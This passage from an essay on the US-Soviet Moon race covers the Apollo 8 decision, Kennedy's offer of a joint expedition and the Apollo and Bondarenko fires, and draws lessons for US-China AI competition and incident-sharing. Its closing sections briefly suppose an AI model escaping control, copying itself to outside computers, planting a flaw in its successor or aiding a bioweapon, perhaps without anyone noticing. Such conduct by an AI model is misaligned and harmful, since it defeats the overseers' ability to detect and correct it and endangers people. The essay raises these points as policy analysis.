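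This absence from the records is not conclusive, since officials might have kept secret intelligence out of their ordinary notes. But the Soviet threat alone would not explain why Low had the idea when he did. In another recollection, quoted by PBS, Borman said Slayton had mentioned both the lander's delay and the CIA report. The delay best explains why NASA changed the mission, and the reports probably made a bold change easier to approve. In September the Soviet Union sent an uncrewed spacecraft, Zond 5, around the Moon and back. That came too late to prompt Low's plan, but NASA acknowledges that it may have added pressure before the final decision in November.

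The risks were large. Apollo 8 would be the first crewed flight of the Saturn V, which had shaken violently and lost two engines on its previous launch, in April. Without a lander, the crew would have no backup engine large enough to bring them home if the capsule's own engine failed in lunar orbit. The flight controller Jerry Bostick thought the plan was "crazy" when he first heard of it.

NASA took the risk in stages. Engineers worked on the rocket's faults, and Webb withheld final approval until Apollo 7 had flown. His successor, Thomas Paine, consulted senior managers and Borman before agreeing. The crew reached lunar orbit on 24 December and returned safely, but one success is not enough evidence to estimate how likely a disaster was.

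The Soviet Union could have tried to send a crew around the Moon first, but Zond 6 lost its cabin air and crashed in November, and officials did not put cosmonauts on the next flight. A year and a half after Soyuz 1, they accepted losing that contest rather than take that kind of risk again.

### Kennedy's offer to go together

Kennedy had twice suggested avoiding the race. When he met Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, just after announcing his deadline, he asked, "Why don't we do it together?" Khrushchev responded warmly but refused the next day because he wanted a disarmament agreement first. On 20 September 1963, Kennedy proposed "a joint expedition to the moon" at the United Nations.

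Moscow did not accept, and Kennedy was assassinated two months later. That autumn, Congress also moved to bar NASA from spending money on a joint landing with a communist country without congressional consent. Lyndon Johnson did not make the offer a priority. Khrushchev's son Sergei later claimed that his father was reconsidering the idea by late 1963, but there is little other evidence for this.

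Sergei Khrushchev also said his father feared that cooperation would reveal how weak the Soviet missile force was. That fear makes sense for the summer of 1961, when Nikita Khrushchev was still bluffing about his missiles and the rocket that had launched Gagarin was a version of the R-7 missile. A country that has exaggerated its strength has an extra reason to refuse a project that could let its partner's engineers see inside its factories. Chinese and American AI developers would face a similar problem if a joint safety project required them to disclose their compute or unreleased models.

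### How far the accidents resemble AI failures

An accident in the Moon race set back only the side that suffered it. The Apollo fire put no Soviet crew in danger and gave Moscow time to catch up, so neither government had a strong interest in the other's safety. An AI system that escaped control or helped someone make a biological weapon could harm people in both countries. Washington therefore has a reason to want safer Chinese models that did not apply to the Soyuz spacecraft. But a developer also bears less of the harm from its own mistake if part of that harm falls abroad.

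Nobody at NASA or in Moscow could overlook the death of a crew. The board could take apart the burned capsule and closely reproduce the fire in a full-scale model. An AI model that had copied itself to outside computers or planted a flaw in its successor might leave no such obvious sign, and developers would keep building on it until somebody noticed. AI companies have paused work after incidents they detected, but those pauses are weak evidence of how they would deal with one they missed.

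NASA also had far more time to spare than an AI developer would. When the capsule burned, NASA had nearly three years left before its deadline, and the Soviet landing programme was well behind. A twenty-month halt would erase the American lead in AI unless Chinese developers also stopped. A company could still manage a shorter pause, especially if it had other unfinished work to do in the meantime, as NASA did.

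Soviet secrecy may have deprived NASA of a warning about oxygen fires. In March 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, was fatally burned in a pressure chamber filled with oxygen-rich air, and Moscow hid the accident until the 1980s. NASA misjudged the danger even though it knew of other oxygen fires, so another report might not have changed its mind. But news that a fire had killed a rival's trainee would have been harder to dismiss than a research paper. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 could carry such a warning, if the government that had the accident were willing to admit it.
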